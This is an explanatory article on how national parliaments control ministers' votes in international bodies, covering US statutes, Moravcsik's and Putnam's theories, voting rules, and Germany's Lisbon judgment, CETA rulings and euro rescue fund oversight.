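# National parliamentary control over governments' votes in international bodies

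## Why parliaments lose control of votes cast abroad, and the tools they use to regain it

Governments make many joint decisions by voting in international bodies. Ministers vote on European laws in the Council of the European Union, directors whom governments appoint or elect vote on loans at the World Bank, and diplomats vote on resolutions at the United Nations. These voters usually take orders from a government, and the national parliament has little say unless a rule gives it one. Parliamentary control of votes abroad refers to such rules, which range from laws that forbid a minister to vote yes without parliament's consent to hearings, held weeks after the vote, where members ask the minister to explain it.

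### Who casts the vote, and on whose orders

American law is unusually explicit that the President controls these votes. The U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, requires the country's representatives at the United Nations to follow the President's instructions at all times, including in every vote they cast under the UN Charter. A matching section covers the International Atomic Energy Agency. The legislature does have a say in who goes, since the President needs the Senate's consent to name representatives to a session of the General Assembly.

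The US Treasury tells American representatives at the World Bank and the regional development banks how to vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Multilateral Development Banks* (2015) traces this to a 1966 executive order in which the President delegated his power to instruct them to the Secretary of the Treasury. Michael Blumenthal, a former Treasury Secretary, said that he had complete authority over their votes and that only the President could overrule him.

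In the EU, the minister often attends the meeting in person. Civil servants and permanent diplomatic representatives prepare it and sometimes settle the matter beforehand.

Parliaments usually vote on the treaty that sets up an international body, but not on the body's later decisions. By consenting to the treaty, a parliament has already agreed that a council or committee (a treaty body) may take decisions under it. In most legal systems, a later vote under the treaty therefore does not count as a new commitment that needs fresh consent. A body that meets every few weeks also could hardly wait for each member's parliament to debate each item.

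*Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (Moravcsik 1994) showed how little control national parliaments had over everyday legislation in the European Community, the EU's forerunner. Revisions of the founding treaty needed parliamentary approval and, in some countries, a referendum, but most everyday legislation needed neither. Regulations took effect at once. Member states had to carry directives into national law, but they could often do so by administrative circular, and only 8 percent of directives came before the French National Assembly. A parliament that did receive a directive could do little with it, because national courts had to strike down any statute that contradicted European law.

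Published designs for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would put parliaments in the same position. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. Several governments would sponsor and oversee the project and steer it by vote. Their parliaments might approve the founding treaty once, after which officials would vote for years on how to build the system and what to use it for.

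### The chain of delegation

Political scientists often describe democracy as a chain of delegation, in which each actor hands a task to the next and then tries to check the next one's work. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a study of 17 West European countries, follows four stages: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet as a whole to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. A vote abroad lengthens the chain. Someone in a ministry instructs a representative, who votes, and the international body reaches a decision that may differ from what any single government wanted.

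According to Moravcsik, whoever delegates a task needs both a procedure for blocking or punishing the agent and enough knowledge to tell whether the agent did as asked. Much of that knowledge is lost between the international body and the national parliament.

Parliaments lose control of votes cast abroad partly because they lack information about the negotiations. Some of it is kept secret. In the European Community of the early 1990s, governments debated and voted almost entirely off the public record, and the details of late-night package deals were often unclear even afterwards. The Council now votes on legislation in public, though much of the bargaining before the vote still happens in private. Other information arrives too late, because the terms under negotiation change before a parliament can deliberate and send instructions. Parliaments also don't request some of the information.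 The parties that hold a majority in parliament are usually the parties in government, and they see little short-term benefit in pressing their own ministers for papers.

Legislators with small staffs had little chance of following US votes on development bank loans when even other government departments could not follow them. In 1973 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the committee through which these departments were supposed to advise the Treasury on the loans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's members rarely had adequate information to judge them. The auditors' draft called the committee a "rubber stamp", but the final version omitted the phrase after the Treasury objected.

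### The case that international bodies strengthen governments

Moravcsik argues that international cooperation attracts governments in large part because it helps them "cut slack", his term for loosening the hold that parliaments, interest groups and other domestic actors have on them. International bodies help them do this in four ways.

He calls the first "initiative". Only governments can make international proposals, and parliament can only accept or reject the finished deal, since reopening it would mean renegotiating with everyone. The second is institutions, the legal procedures just described, which give opponents few chances to block a decision. The third is information. Ministers know what the other governments would really have accepted, while their critics at home have to guess, so ministers can easily claim credit or blame foreigners. The last is ideas. A policy that several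 governments have jointly labelled "European" is harder to attack than the same policy under a national label.

His most vivid example is the French steel industry. Between 1981 and 1983 the French government spent about 15 billion francs a year on subsidies to its steel companies, up from 4 billion a year previously. In 1984 President Mitterrand changed course, and his government began to press for stricter European controls on the industry. Jacques Leprette, then France's permanent representative in Brussels, later recalled quietly telling the European Commission that Paris wanted to dismiss 3,000 workers in the Longwy basin and that it was up to the Commission to do it. The government got the cuts it wanted, and the Commission took the blame for them.

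Moravcsik's cases are a demanding test of his argument because he deliberately chose countries where adjusting to a European policy was most costly, and where domestic opposition ought therefore to have been strongest. But four cases, all from European economic policy, are not enough to establish how often governments escape control elsewhere. He also concedes that in farm policy the threat of losing votes may hold governments back.

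His account of parliaments is also out of date in places. He reported that German attempts to scrutinise the government during negotiations had mostly failed in court or been ignored by the government. Fifteen years later, in the Lisbon judgment, Germany's Constitutional Court made certain European votes depend on the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house. He did count Denmark, where ministers must get a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they negotiate, among the countries with more active parliaments, but noted that critics there still found the oversight weak.

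### Tying the government's hands

A parliament that foresees the problem can act before its government goes abroad, and the government may even gain from this. The argument goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on a visible inability to make concessions. If the law limits what the executive can accept, the other side knows that pushing for more is pointless.

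Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, turned the observation into a general model, the two-level game. At one level, a government bargains with foreign governments. At the other, it needs approval at home, either by a formal vote in parliament or by something looser, such as the cooperation of trade unions. The deals that would win approval at home are its "win-set", and an agreement is possible only where both sides' win-sets overlap.

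Suppose two governments are dividing the 100 million euro cost of a laboratory, and each will pay at most 60 million. The first government must then pay between 40 and 60 million, and if they split the difference it pays 50 million. Now suppose its parliament gives the minister a mandate, a negotiating position the minister is expected to keep to, with a ceiling of 50 million. The range shrinks to between 40 and 50 million, and splitting the difference gives 45 million, which saves the first government 5 million. If the parliament then lowers the ceiling to 35 million, the laboratory is not built, because the second government still insists that the first pay at least 40 million.

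Negotiators often cite the need for approval at home to strengthen their position. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators, the two-thirds majority required for ratification. But a parliament that restricts its minister too tightly can block an acceptable deal, even when it is not being greedy. In a divided parliament, a majority might approve either of two deals over no deal, although more members prefer one of them. If the parliament orders the minister to accept only the favourite, it rules out the other, which may be the only deal the foreign government could accept. Putnam makes this point against binding instructions given in advance.

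Putnam's theory is compatible with Moravcsik's, since both describe things that governments do. Putnam's opening example, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, looks a lot like cutting slack, because the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt let foreign governments push him into a budget stimulus that he privately favoured but might never have got past his opponents at home. The two accounts differ on whether a government mainly wants a better bargain abroad or more freedom at home. A government that mainly wants the freedom will not ask its parliament for a mandate, so the parliament has to impose one.

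Parliaments can also lose control because of timing. In Putnam's model, negotiators are constrained because they expect their agreement to need ratification. Votes in treaty bodies often are not followed by ratification. The decision may take effect as soon as the vote is over, so a parliament that wants to constrain it has to act beforehand.

### Voting rules, and when a tied vote counts

The parliament in the laboratory example had leverage only because the other government could not go ahead without its minister. In an international body, the voting rules determine whether the other governments can go ahead without one minister.

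Unanimity means that every member must agree to a decision. Changes to the EU's founding treaties require unanimity, so a single government can block them.

A qualified majority is a required share larger than half, which may be counted by votes, members or population. When Moravcsik wrote, the Council's twelve governments could pass many laws with a little over two-thirds of the votes. Most EU laws now need the support of at least 55 percent of member states, which together must have at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

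Under weighted voting, members have votes in proportion to their capital, population or another measure. At the World Bank, votes largely follow shareholdings, so the United States, the largest shareholder, has the most.

A vote is pivotal if casting it the other way would change the result. Suppose four governments have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 70 to pass. The first three are in favour, which gives it 90. If the government with 30 votes switches to no, the proposal fails with 60, so that government's vote is pivotal. If the government with 20 switches instead, the proposal still passes with 70.

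The voting rule largely determines what a parliament can achieve by binding its minister. Under unanimity, a binding mandate can block a decision or improve it. Under majority voting, the parliament of the government with 20 votes can order a no vote but gets only a recorded objection, unless the other governments would rather make a concession than outvote one member. In the laboratory example, the overly strict mandate would then lead to a decision on the other governments' terms instead of deadlock.

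Moravcsik thought that majority voting helped governments at home because domestic opponents could no longer stop a measure by winning over their own minister. They also needed enough other governments to form a blocking minority. Former national representatives said that a minister could also blame foreign colleagues for outvoting her. According to one account he quotes, further marginalising the House of Commons on trade was an unstated bonus for the Thatcher government when it accepted more majority voting in the 1980s.

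### Comparing the tools

Parliaments have responded by inventing many tools, whose names do not translate well between countries. The tools can be compared by their timing, force, default vote and sanction.

Parliament can act before or after the vote. Beforehand, it can give the government a mandate or require prior approval, which means the government may vote yes only once parliament has consented by law or resolution. Afterwards, it can hold hearings, cut budgets or refuse to pass implementing laws. A government can also gain time by entering a scrutiny reservation, a notice in the international body that it cannot yet commit itself because its parliament has not finished its scrutiny.

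Parliament's tools differ in force, meaning whether the government has to obey them. An instruction, in the strict sense, is an order to the representative to vote in a stated way, while a resolution that only recommends a position leaves the choice to the minister. Even a binding order covers only the country's own vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress may decide how American directors at an international bank vote on particular types of loan, but it cannot direct the bank to approve or refuse them.

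The default vote is how the representative must vote if parliament has not decided. People tend to overlook it, but it can matter more than the other features when the international body sets a short deadline. If the government needs prior approval, a parliament that does nothing in effect forbids a yes vote, whereas if parliament has only a right to object, doing nothing leaves the government free. A busy or divided parliament will often do nothing, so whoever sets the default decides a fair number of votes in advance.

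An international body will normally count a vote as cast, so any penalty for a government that votes against its parliament's wishes has to come from home. A court may impose one if someone has the right to sue. Parliament may also withhold money. American administrations know that they must return to Congress for the next contribution to the development banks, so views that members express in hearings have often shifted policy without any binding order. Finally, parliament may remove a minister or the whole government through a vote of no confidence.

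Severe sanctions can be ineffective. Under the U.S. Code, certain authority connected with American participation in the International Atomic Energy Agency lapses if the Senate formally refuses its consent to an amendment of the agency's statute. A threat on that scale is hard to use over an ordinary vote, because legislators who dislike one decision may still support the agency, just as a governing party may dislike one vote and still want its ministers to stay in office. Moravcsik adds that attacking a whole institution tends to bring its other supporters to its defense, which may leave the disputed decision more secure than before.

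## Germany: the Lisbon judgment and the votes that need the Bundestag's approval

Germany's Responsibility for Integration Act lists votes in the European Union on which the government must vote no unless parliament has first approved a yes. Parliament passed the act in September 2009 because the country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, had told it to take more control. The court gave that order in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), which lawyers usually call the Lisbon judgment.

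The case concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which amended the EU's founding treaties, gave the EU new powers and moved more of its decisions to qualified majority voting. The Bundestag had approved the treaty in 2008, together with a statute on parliament's rights in EU affairs. Members of the Bundestag, the parliamentary group of the left-wing party Die Linke and several other citizens then went to court.

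### How the right to vote became a ground for suing

A German citizen who brings a constitutional complaint has to show a violation of his or her own rights. No one has an individual right to a well-designed EU, so the complainants relied on Article 38 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees the right to vote in Bundestag elections. The Court accepted that the Bundestag violates this right if it transfers too much of its power, because electing it would then mean little. The judges tied the right to human dignity and to Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which protects the constitution's democratic core from any amendment. They also refused to weigh democracy against other interests, so the benefits of European cooperation cannot justify leaving the Bundestag without important powers.

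Under the Court's reading of Article 38, any voter can ask the judges to intervene. This matters for enforcement because a parliamentary majority rarely wants to punish its own government. In the Lisbon case, the Court rejected the application that Die Linke's group had brought over the Bundestag's rights, but the complaints based on the right to vote partly succeeded.

Article 23 of the Basic Law lets Germany transfer sovereign powers to the EU by a law, which also needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state (Länder) governments. The EU has only the powers that the treaties confer on it. According to the Court, parliament may not let the EU extend its own powers, an authority German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. If it did, nobody could tell from the approval law what the EU would later do, and voters could not hold the Bundestag responsible for it.

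The Court accepted that an approval law can only outline a programme, and that the EU's institutions will develop political aims of their own and interpret their powers broadly. But it was concerned about provisions that let governments change the treaties without a new round of ratification.

The best known is the general bridging clause, or *passerelle*. It allows the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, to decide unanimously that ministers will from then on settle a subject by qualified majority instead of unanimity. If the leaders did this for a tax matter, the German chancellor would, with one vote, give up Germany's veto over every later proposal on it, and no parliament would need to ratify the change.

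The Court held that the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have a "responsibility for integration" (*Integrationsverantwortung*). Where governments can change the treaties without ratification, both must take part in the decision at home, and they stay responsible for as long as the treaty operates. For these decisions, the Court thus rejected the usual view that a parliament's consent to a treaty covers whatever governments later decide under it.

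The judges did not think the government's own veto was a sufficient safeguard, because they believed national representatives might not always realise how much veto power they were giving up for future cases. If Moravcsik is right that governments like to escape control at home, some representatives might vote yes knowingly, to avoid that control.

### Why silence is not consent

Under the Lisbon Treaty's general bridging clause, any national parliament could stop a proposed change by objecting within six months. If none objected, the change could go ahead.

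The Court held that this right to object could not replace ratification. Before the German representative may agree to use the general bridging clause, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat must pass a law. The Court required only parliament's approval, not a law, for several special bridging clauses. These cover subjects that the treaty already defines narrowly, such as certain environmental measures. Parliament could set itself a deadline for deciding, but its silence could not count as approval.

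The Court reasoned that by approving such a change, the two chambers determine Germany's legal obligations and take political responsibility for them before the citizens. A chamber that lets a deadline pass has taken no position that voters could later judge. The Court also ruled that the chambers cannot consent in the abstract to future proposals. Otherwise a majority friendly to the government could have passed one law approving every later use of the bridging clauses, leaving the government as free as before.

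Under the treaty, opponents in the Bundestag needed a majority to stop a change, whereas since the judgment the government has needed a majority to make one. This matters less than it might seem, because the same parties usually form the majority either way. But because a law is now required, ministers have to bring the question to the floor and defend it in public, and they can't rely on the Bundestag being too busy to object.

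The constitutional amendment that parliament had passed alongside the Lisbon Treaty allowed a quarter of the Bundestag's members to require it to sue before the EU's Court of Justice on the ground that the EU had taken over a matter better left to the member states. The Federal Constitutional Court approved this, noting that the opposition would otherwise depend on the majority, which might protect the government by choosing not to use the Bundestag's rights.

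The treaty could pass even though the accompanying statute failed, because each of the treaty changes that worried the Federal Constitutional Court needed Germany's agreement. German law could therefore supply the missing control by regulating how the German representative voted, without reopening negotiations with the other 26 governments. *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the Court's press release on the judgment, reported no decisive objection to the approval of the treaty.

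The accompanying statute should have provided that control, but it dealt mainly with parliament's right to object and gave the two chambers too little say over approval. On some subjects the Bundestag could not object if the Bundesrat disagreed. A cooperation agreement that the Bundestag and the government signed in 2006 did not make up for these shortcomings, partly because its legal status was unclear.

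The Court barred Germany from depositing its instrument of ratification, the document that completes a country's consent to a treaty, until a statute with the missing rights was in force. The treaty could not take effect without Germany, so the government, which wanted the treaty, had a strong reason to get the statute passed quickly. Parliament passed it within three months, and Germany deposited the instrument on 25 September 2009.

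### The Responsibility for Integration Act

The Responsibility for Integration Act requires a law to approve some EU decisions and only a resolution of the Bundestag to approve others.

| Section | EU decision | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simplified revision of the treaty rules on the EU's internal policies | Law |
| 3(1)–(2) | Joining the European Convention on Human Rights; the system of EU revenue; new rights for EU citizens; a uniform procedure for European elections; European intellectual property rights | Law |
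| 3(3) | A common EU defence | Resolution before the vote, and a law after it |
| 4 | The general bridging clause; the bridging clause for cross-border family law | Law |
| 5 | Majority voting on further foreign policy decisions and on the EU's multi-year budget framework | Resolution |
| 6 | Easier voting rules in parts of labour and environmental policy, and among groups of states that cooperate more closely | Resolution |
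| 7 | New entries on the list of serious crimes on which the EU may legislate; wider powers for the European Public Prosecutor; changes to the statute of the European Investment Bank | Law |
| 8 | The flexibility clause, for measures that serve the EU's goals but for which the treaties provide no specific power | Law |
| 9 | The emergency brake | The representative must use it if the Bundestag says so |

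The Bundestag can pass a resolution in a single vote, but the Bundesrat must also vote where the subject touches the powers of the states. A law takes longer because it has to pass through the whole legislative process and enter into force. According to the Lisbon judgment, a treaty change that would alter the content of the Basic Law needs the approval of two-thirds of the members of both chambers, so part of the opposition can normally block it.

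Section 2 and the first two paragraphs of section 3 resemble ordinary ratification, in that the governments decide in Brussels and Germany then approves the decision by law. From the third paragraph of section 3 up to section 8, the Act controls the vote itself. The German representative may vote yes only after parliament has approved, and must otherwise vote no.

The Act also forbids the representative to abstain without approval, although the court had mentioned only consent. In the EU, an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision, so a proposal passes if 26 governments vote yes and Germany abstains. Without the ban, a government could have let a treaty change through without approval by abstaining instead of voting yes.

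Every vote that the Act controls in this way requires unanimity, so Germany can defeat the proposal by voting against it. These votes are often about whether Germany should give up that veto.

Section 9 covers the emergency brake, which allows a government to suspend a draft EU law on criminal justice, or on social security for workers who move between countries, and refer it to the European Council. The German representative must use the brake if the Bundestag orders it, and the Bundesrat can give the same order when the draft mainly affects the states. If neither chamber acts, the Act does not stop the draft from going forward. The Court had also held that the government may use the brake only on parliament's instructions, but section 9 leaves out that restriction.

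To ensure that parliament hears about proposals in time, the Act obliges the government to inform both chambers early, continuously and as a rule in writing. Within two weeks of forwarding a proposal, the government must explain what it would mean for the treaties and whether approval by law is necessary. The government therefore makes the first judgment about parliament's rights, but parliament can disagree, and the Court may have to decide. Both chambers must also keep the EU's deadlines in mind. The Act sets no penalty for missing one, but the representative has to vote no if they do.

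### Ordinary EU votes

Most votes that ministers cast in the Council fall under Article 23(3) of the Basic Law, not the Act. Article 23(3) requires the government to let the Bundestag state its opinion before Germany takes part in EU lawmaking, and to take that opinion into account in the negotiations.

Under a separate statute on cooperation in EU affairs, if the government cannot get one of the Bundestag's main concerns accepted, it must enter a scrutiny reservation in the Council and try to reach agreement with the Bundestag before the final vote. It may still depart from the Bundestag's opinion for important reasons of foreign or integration policy. If the Bundestag has stated no opinion, the government can vote as it likes.

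The opposition also gets little from Article 23(3), because the Bundestag adopts its opinions by majority, and a group that cannot win the vote has to turn to the courts. In September 2016, Die Linke's group asked the Bundestag to declare under Article 23(3) that signing a trade agreement with Canada, and applying it provisionally, would violate the Basic Law and EU law (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021).

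One argument for the looser rule is that ministers settle most of these questions by qualified majority, where a strict mandate can get a minister outvoted. But the rule also means that the Bundestag's strongest powers cover a few unusual decisions, while ordinary EU laws, which affect people far more often, fall under the weaker procedure.

### The Act in use

The Act covers even technical decisions, such as how much the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, may lend. Article 16(5) of the bank's statute caps its lending in proportion to its capital and reserves, and in 2024 the bank asked to raise the cap from 250 to 290 percent. Section 7 of the Act applies to any change in the statute, so without a German law, the German representative in the Council would have had to vote no, and the request would have failed.

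The Bundestag passed the law on 19 December 2024. The Bundesrat, the second chamber, consented the next day (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2*, 2024).

The Bundestag approved the change when the government had no majority, which makes this a better test than the subject suggests. Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition had broken up in November, and he had lost a confidence vote three days before the approval. His government needed votes from parties outside it, and a new election was coming. The episode suggests that a default no need not stop Germany from agreeing to a proposal when few people object, but it doesn't show what would happen with a proposal that divided the parties.

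Section 3 has covered more important decisions. In March 2021 the Bundestag passed a law approving a new system of EU revenue, which also allowed the EU to borrow for its pandemic recovery fund.

### CETA: a committee where Germany had no seat

The Lisbon judgment dealt with votes that German representatives cast. A few years later, opponents of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada asked the Court to extend the judgment's reasoning to a treaty body where Germany would not be represented. About 193,000 people joined the constitutional complaints, and Die Linke's group brought a separate action on the Bundestag's behalf.

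The CETA Joint Committee is a treaty body made up of representatives of the EU and Canada, co-chaired by the Canadian trade minister and the European trade commissioner. Its decisions bind both sides once they have completed any necessary internal procedures. The committee can issue interpretations that CETA's investment tribunals must follow, and it can amend the agreement's protocols and annexes, which make up most of the text. The agreement provides that the parties "may" approve such amendments, so it was unclear whether their approval was required.

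Canada and the EU must both agree to any committee decision, so Canada cannot outvote the EU. But other member states could outvote Germany in the Council, which normally decides by qualified majority what the EU's representative will say in the committee. The EU and Canada could then agree on an amendment that would bind Germany even though its government had opposed it and the Bundestag had never considered it.

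The Court heard the case on 12 October 2016, six days before the Council planned to vote on applying most of CETA provisionally (before the member states had ratified it). The opponents wanted a temporary order to stop Germany from voting yes. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) refused on 13 October.

The judges compared the harm each possible mistake would do. If they stopped the vote and CETA later turned out to be constitutional, the agreement might have collapsed for nothing, and other countries would trust Germany and the EU less. If they allowed the vote and CETA turned out to be unconstitutional, the harm would be smaller, provided the government first obtained certain safeguards. They therefore refused to stop the vote but attached conditions.

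The government had to limit provisional application to matters that clearly fell within the EU's powers. The Court expected it to exclude investment protection and the investment tribunals, portfolio investment, international shipping, the recognition of professional qualifications and labour protection. The government also had to ensure that Germany could influence the Joint Committee. The judges suggested that the EU's institutions could agree that the Council would adopt its position unanimously whenever the committee wanted to amend the protocols or annexes. Germany also had to be able to end provisional application on its own. The government read the agreement as allowing this, but the wording was uncertain, so the Court told it to declare its reading formally and notify the other parties.

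The Council took its decision on 28 October 2016, with Germany's consent. Most of the safeguards for the Joint Committee were in statements attached to the minutes. In one, the Council and the member states undertook to adopt positions in the committee by common accord, so Germany would have to agree. In another, the European Commission said it did not intend to propose amendments or binding interpretations during provisional application, at least until the Court had given its final ruling. Opponents filed new applications within days, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) rejected those too on 7 December.

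On 9 February 2022, more than five years after the hearing, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) decided the main case and found that Germany's yes vote had been lawful. Because of the reservations and statements, the Court found that the EU had not exceeded its powers (acted *ultra vires*) and that the decision Germany had voted for did not touch the unchangeable core of the Basic Law.

Some of those safeguards were weaker than the Court's conditions. The Council excluded investment protection and portfolio investment from provisional application, but for professional qualifications and labour it stated only that its decision did not prejudge whether the EU or the member states held the power. It made a similar statement about transport. The Court counted all these matters as exempt. It also found the promise of common accord partly in the statement's drafting history and context, which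 suggests that the wording alone was not conclusive.

The Court assessed only the vote Germany cast in October 2016, based on a reasonable reading of the decision at that time. It refused to consider how the governments had applied CETA since then, although the committees had already started work. It added that German authorities must still resist any step that exceeds the EU's powers and, if they fail, can end provisional application as a last resort.

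The Court doubted that the Joint Committee's decisions would have enough democratic legitimacy, but held that it did not have to decide this while the safeguards applied. Markus Krajewski, a law professor, noted in *Vorläufig teilweise verfassungskonform* (2022) that the judges needed just 29 paragraphs to deal with the merits of what people had called the largest constitutional complaint in history.

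The campaigners claimed a partial victory. According to foodwatch's *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022), the Joint Committee could no longer decide without the German government and the Bundestag. The order clearly supports the claim about the government, since the Court relied on the need for Germany's consent in the Council, but the Court did not make that consent depend on a vote in the Bundestag. The Bundestag can state an opinion under Article 23(3), but the Responsibility for Integration Act does not require its approval before a German minister can approve a position for the Joint Committee.

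At the time of the Lisbon judgment in 2009, Germany already had a veto, and the Court could put parliament in control of it by changing German law. For CETA, the government first had to obtain a veto from its partners. The Court could not order them to grant one and could only threaten to stop Germany from voting yes. That threat worked because the other governments wanted the agreement and could not start applying it without Germany.

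Germany ratified CETA in January 2023. Three campaign groups then lodged a new complaint. According to Agence Europe's *Three German NGOs lodge a constitutional appeal against ratification of CETA*, it was aimed at the committees and tribunals. The Court had avoided a final answer on that part of the agreement.

### Critics and defenders of the Lisbon judgment

Many legal scholars attacked the Lisbon judgment, partly for its account of what a state must keep for itself. The judges named criminal law, the use of force by police and soldiers, the main decisions on taxing and spending, social policy, and culturally sensitive fields such as schools, family law and religion. They required Germany to keep enough room to shape these fields, and insisted that the EU could not interfere at all with the requirement that the Bundestag consent to sending troops abroad. They justified the list mainly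 by saying that people had always considered such matters crucial to democratic self-government. Daniel Halberstam and Christoph Möllers objected in the *German Law Journal* in 2009 that the list had little support in the text of the constitution.

Christoph Schönberger, in the same journal, criticised the standard by which the Court judged European democracy. The judges found the European Parliament insufficiently democratic because small countries have more seats per voter than large ones, and because it does not support a government as a national parliament does. Yet they also held that Germany could not join a European federal state without a new constitution. The Court therefore faulted the EU for falling short of a nation state's democracy while barring German representatives from fixing this by turning the EU into a state.

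The Court's defenders can reply that these passages did not block anything, since the judges approved the whole treaty and described taking part in European integration as a constitutional duty. The control they demanded applies to decisions that change the treaties or stretch the EU's powers, not to everyday lawmaking. Britain also had such control already, under a 2008 statute cited in the judgment that required parliament's approval for comparable decisions, without any time limit.

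The amount of power the Court gave itself is harder to defend. It asked the Bundestag to take responsibility but kept the final say on whether the Bundestag had done so. It also claimed the sole right in Germany to declare that an EU act exceeds the EU's powers or violates the core of the Basic Law. One could answer that somebody has to enforce parliament's rights when the majority will not, and that every voter can now ask the Court to do so. But the CETA cases show how cautious the judges become when other countries are waiting for Germany's vote. They gave the government wide discretion in foreign affairs, accepted its assurances and let it vote yes.

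The German rule also has a drawback for the other member states. If all 27 parliaments adopted it, any one of them could block a minor change, such as a higher lending cap for a bank, just by not acting on it. Supporters of the judgment would probably accept that for treaty changes, which are supposed to be difficult. The case is less clear for the flexibility clause, which is meant to let the EU act where the treaties have left a gap, because the German rule requires a full law each time, however small the measure.

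## Germany: the Bundestag's control of votes in the euro rescue fund

The Bundestag has more control over German votes in the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) than over most German votes in the EU. The ESM lends to euro countries that can no longer borrow on the markets at affordable interest rates. Germany's finance minister may not vote for a new loan programme until the full Bundestag has approved it.

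The euro countries set up the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) in 2012, during their debt crisis. It is outside the EU's institutions and has its own treaty and voting rules. Each of its 21 members sends its finance minister to the Board of Governors, which takes the main decisions, and each minister appoints a member of the Board of Directors, which handles much of the rest. The ESM borrows on the markets and lends the money on. Investors trust it because its members have promised about 715 billion euros in capital. Members pay in about 82 billion of this and owe the rest only if the ESM calls for it.

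### When a German no blocks a loan

ESM members have votes in proportion to their capital. The ESM's *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026) gives Germany 26.5090 percent, France 19.9072 percent and Italy 17.4931 percent.

Loans normally need "mutual agreement", which means that no member votes against the loan, though members may abstain. A faster emergency procedure requires only 85 percent of the votes cast. It applies if the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that delay would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area.

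Germany holds 26.5090 percent of the votes, so if it alone votes no in an emergency, the loan gets 73.4910 percent and fails. If only the Netherlands votes no, the loan gets 94.4172 percent and passes. It would still pass, with 88.7228 percent, if Austria, Finland, Slovakia and Estonia also voted no. The parliaments of smaller creditor countries can therefore block a loan in ordinary times but may lose that power in a crisis, while the Bundestag keeps it.

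| Majority | Main uses | Members that can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual agreement | Loans and their conditions; changes in capital | Any member |
| 85 percent | Loans in an emergency | Germany, France, Italy |
| 80 percent | Choice of Managing Director; accounts; internal rules | Germany |
| Simple majority | Calls for capital to replace losses | None |

Germany can veto a loan only by voting against it. If its representative stayed away, the other 20 members would still exceed the treaty's quorum of two-thirds of members and votes, and they could approve the loan unanimously among themselves.

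Germany also cannot block every demand for money. The Board of Directors can call in capital by simple majority after losses, and the Managing Director must do so without any vote if the ESM might otherwise miss a payment to its creditors. Members then have seven days to pay, and a member that does not pay loses its votes until it does. The Bundestag therefore has to act before the ESM lends if it wants to limit Germany's risk.

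### From consultation to consent

The Bundestag started with much weaker rights. In 2010 the euro countries created a temporary fund, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), and a German statute let the finance ministry guarantee up to 123 billion euros of the fund's borrowing. The government only had to try to reach agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee before giving a guarantee. If there were compelling reasons, it could give the guarantee first and inform the committee afterwards.

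Several citizens challenged the statute, again relying on their right to vote. On 7 September 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it but interpreted it more strictly. The Bundestag's budget committee noted that month that the government now had to obtain the committee's consent beforehand, except in compelling cases.

The judges reasoned that voters elect a parliament largely to decide on taxes and spending. If other governments could commit German money, the Bundestag would merely carry out decisions it had not made. It therefore had to approve each large aid measure individually and keep enough influence over how the fund used the money. The judges were applying the Lisbon judgment's idea of responsibility for integration to the budget.

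### The nine-member committee

The Bundestag then passed a law that went further than the Court had required, which took effect on 14 October 2011. The law raised the guarantee limit to 211 billion euros and gave the EFSF new powers, such as buying government bonds. In return, it barred the German representative from voting yes or abstaining on major decisions until the Bundestag had passed a resolution in favour.

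But the new law made an exception for especially urgent or confidential matters, which a few members of the 41-member budget committee would decide in place of the full Bundestag. The law required the smallest group that gave every parliamentary group a seat and kept the balance between government and opposition. That meant nine members.

The law presumed urgency or confidentiality for three measures meant to stop a crisis from spreading: precautionary credit lines, loans to recapitalise banks, and purchases of government bonds from investors on the secondary market. The government could also claim urgency or confidentiality for other measures, but a country's first request for an ordinary loan always went to the full Bundestag.

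The Bundestag elected the committee's nine members on 26 October. Peter Danckert and Swen Schulz, two Social Democrats who were not among them, went to the Federal Constitutional Court the next day. The court stopped the committee from acting that same day (*Temporary injunction regarding the euro rescue package*, 2011).

The Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvE 8/11* (2012), the main ruling in the case, sets out the arguments for the nine-member committee. The Bundestag, defending its law, said that a crisis could spread from one country to another within days or even hours. The government, which joined the case in the Bundestag's support, pointed out that political events had raised yields on Italian bonds by almost a percentage point in one day. Leaks could also defeat a rescue, and the Bundestag's rules for classified papers restricted copying and even telephone calls. The government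 doubted that 41 members, let alone 620, could work quickly under those rules. It added that the full Bundestag had elected the nine members directly, and that the old statute would have let the government act in some cases without prior approval.

On 28 February 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously rejected most of the arrangement that let a small committee make decisions about the euro rescue fund (EFSF) on the Bundestag's behalf. The Bundestag normally exercises its budget powers through all its members and in public debate, and the committee excluded 611 of them. The Court accepted that the need for speed or secrecy could justify this, but only where it was absolutely necessary, and it examined the EFSF's measures to see which ones met that test.

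The need for speed did not justify leaving any decisions to the nine-member panel. Most of the EFSF's procedures began with a country's application and an assessment of its economy, so there was normally time to call a meeting. Nine members are easier to assemble than the budget committee's 41, but the panel had no substitutes, so a few absences could have left it unable to decide. The budget committee had substitutes and needed only 21 members present.

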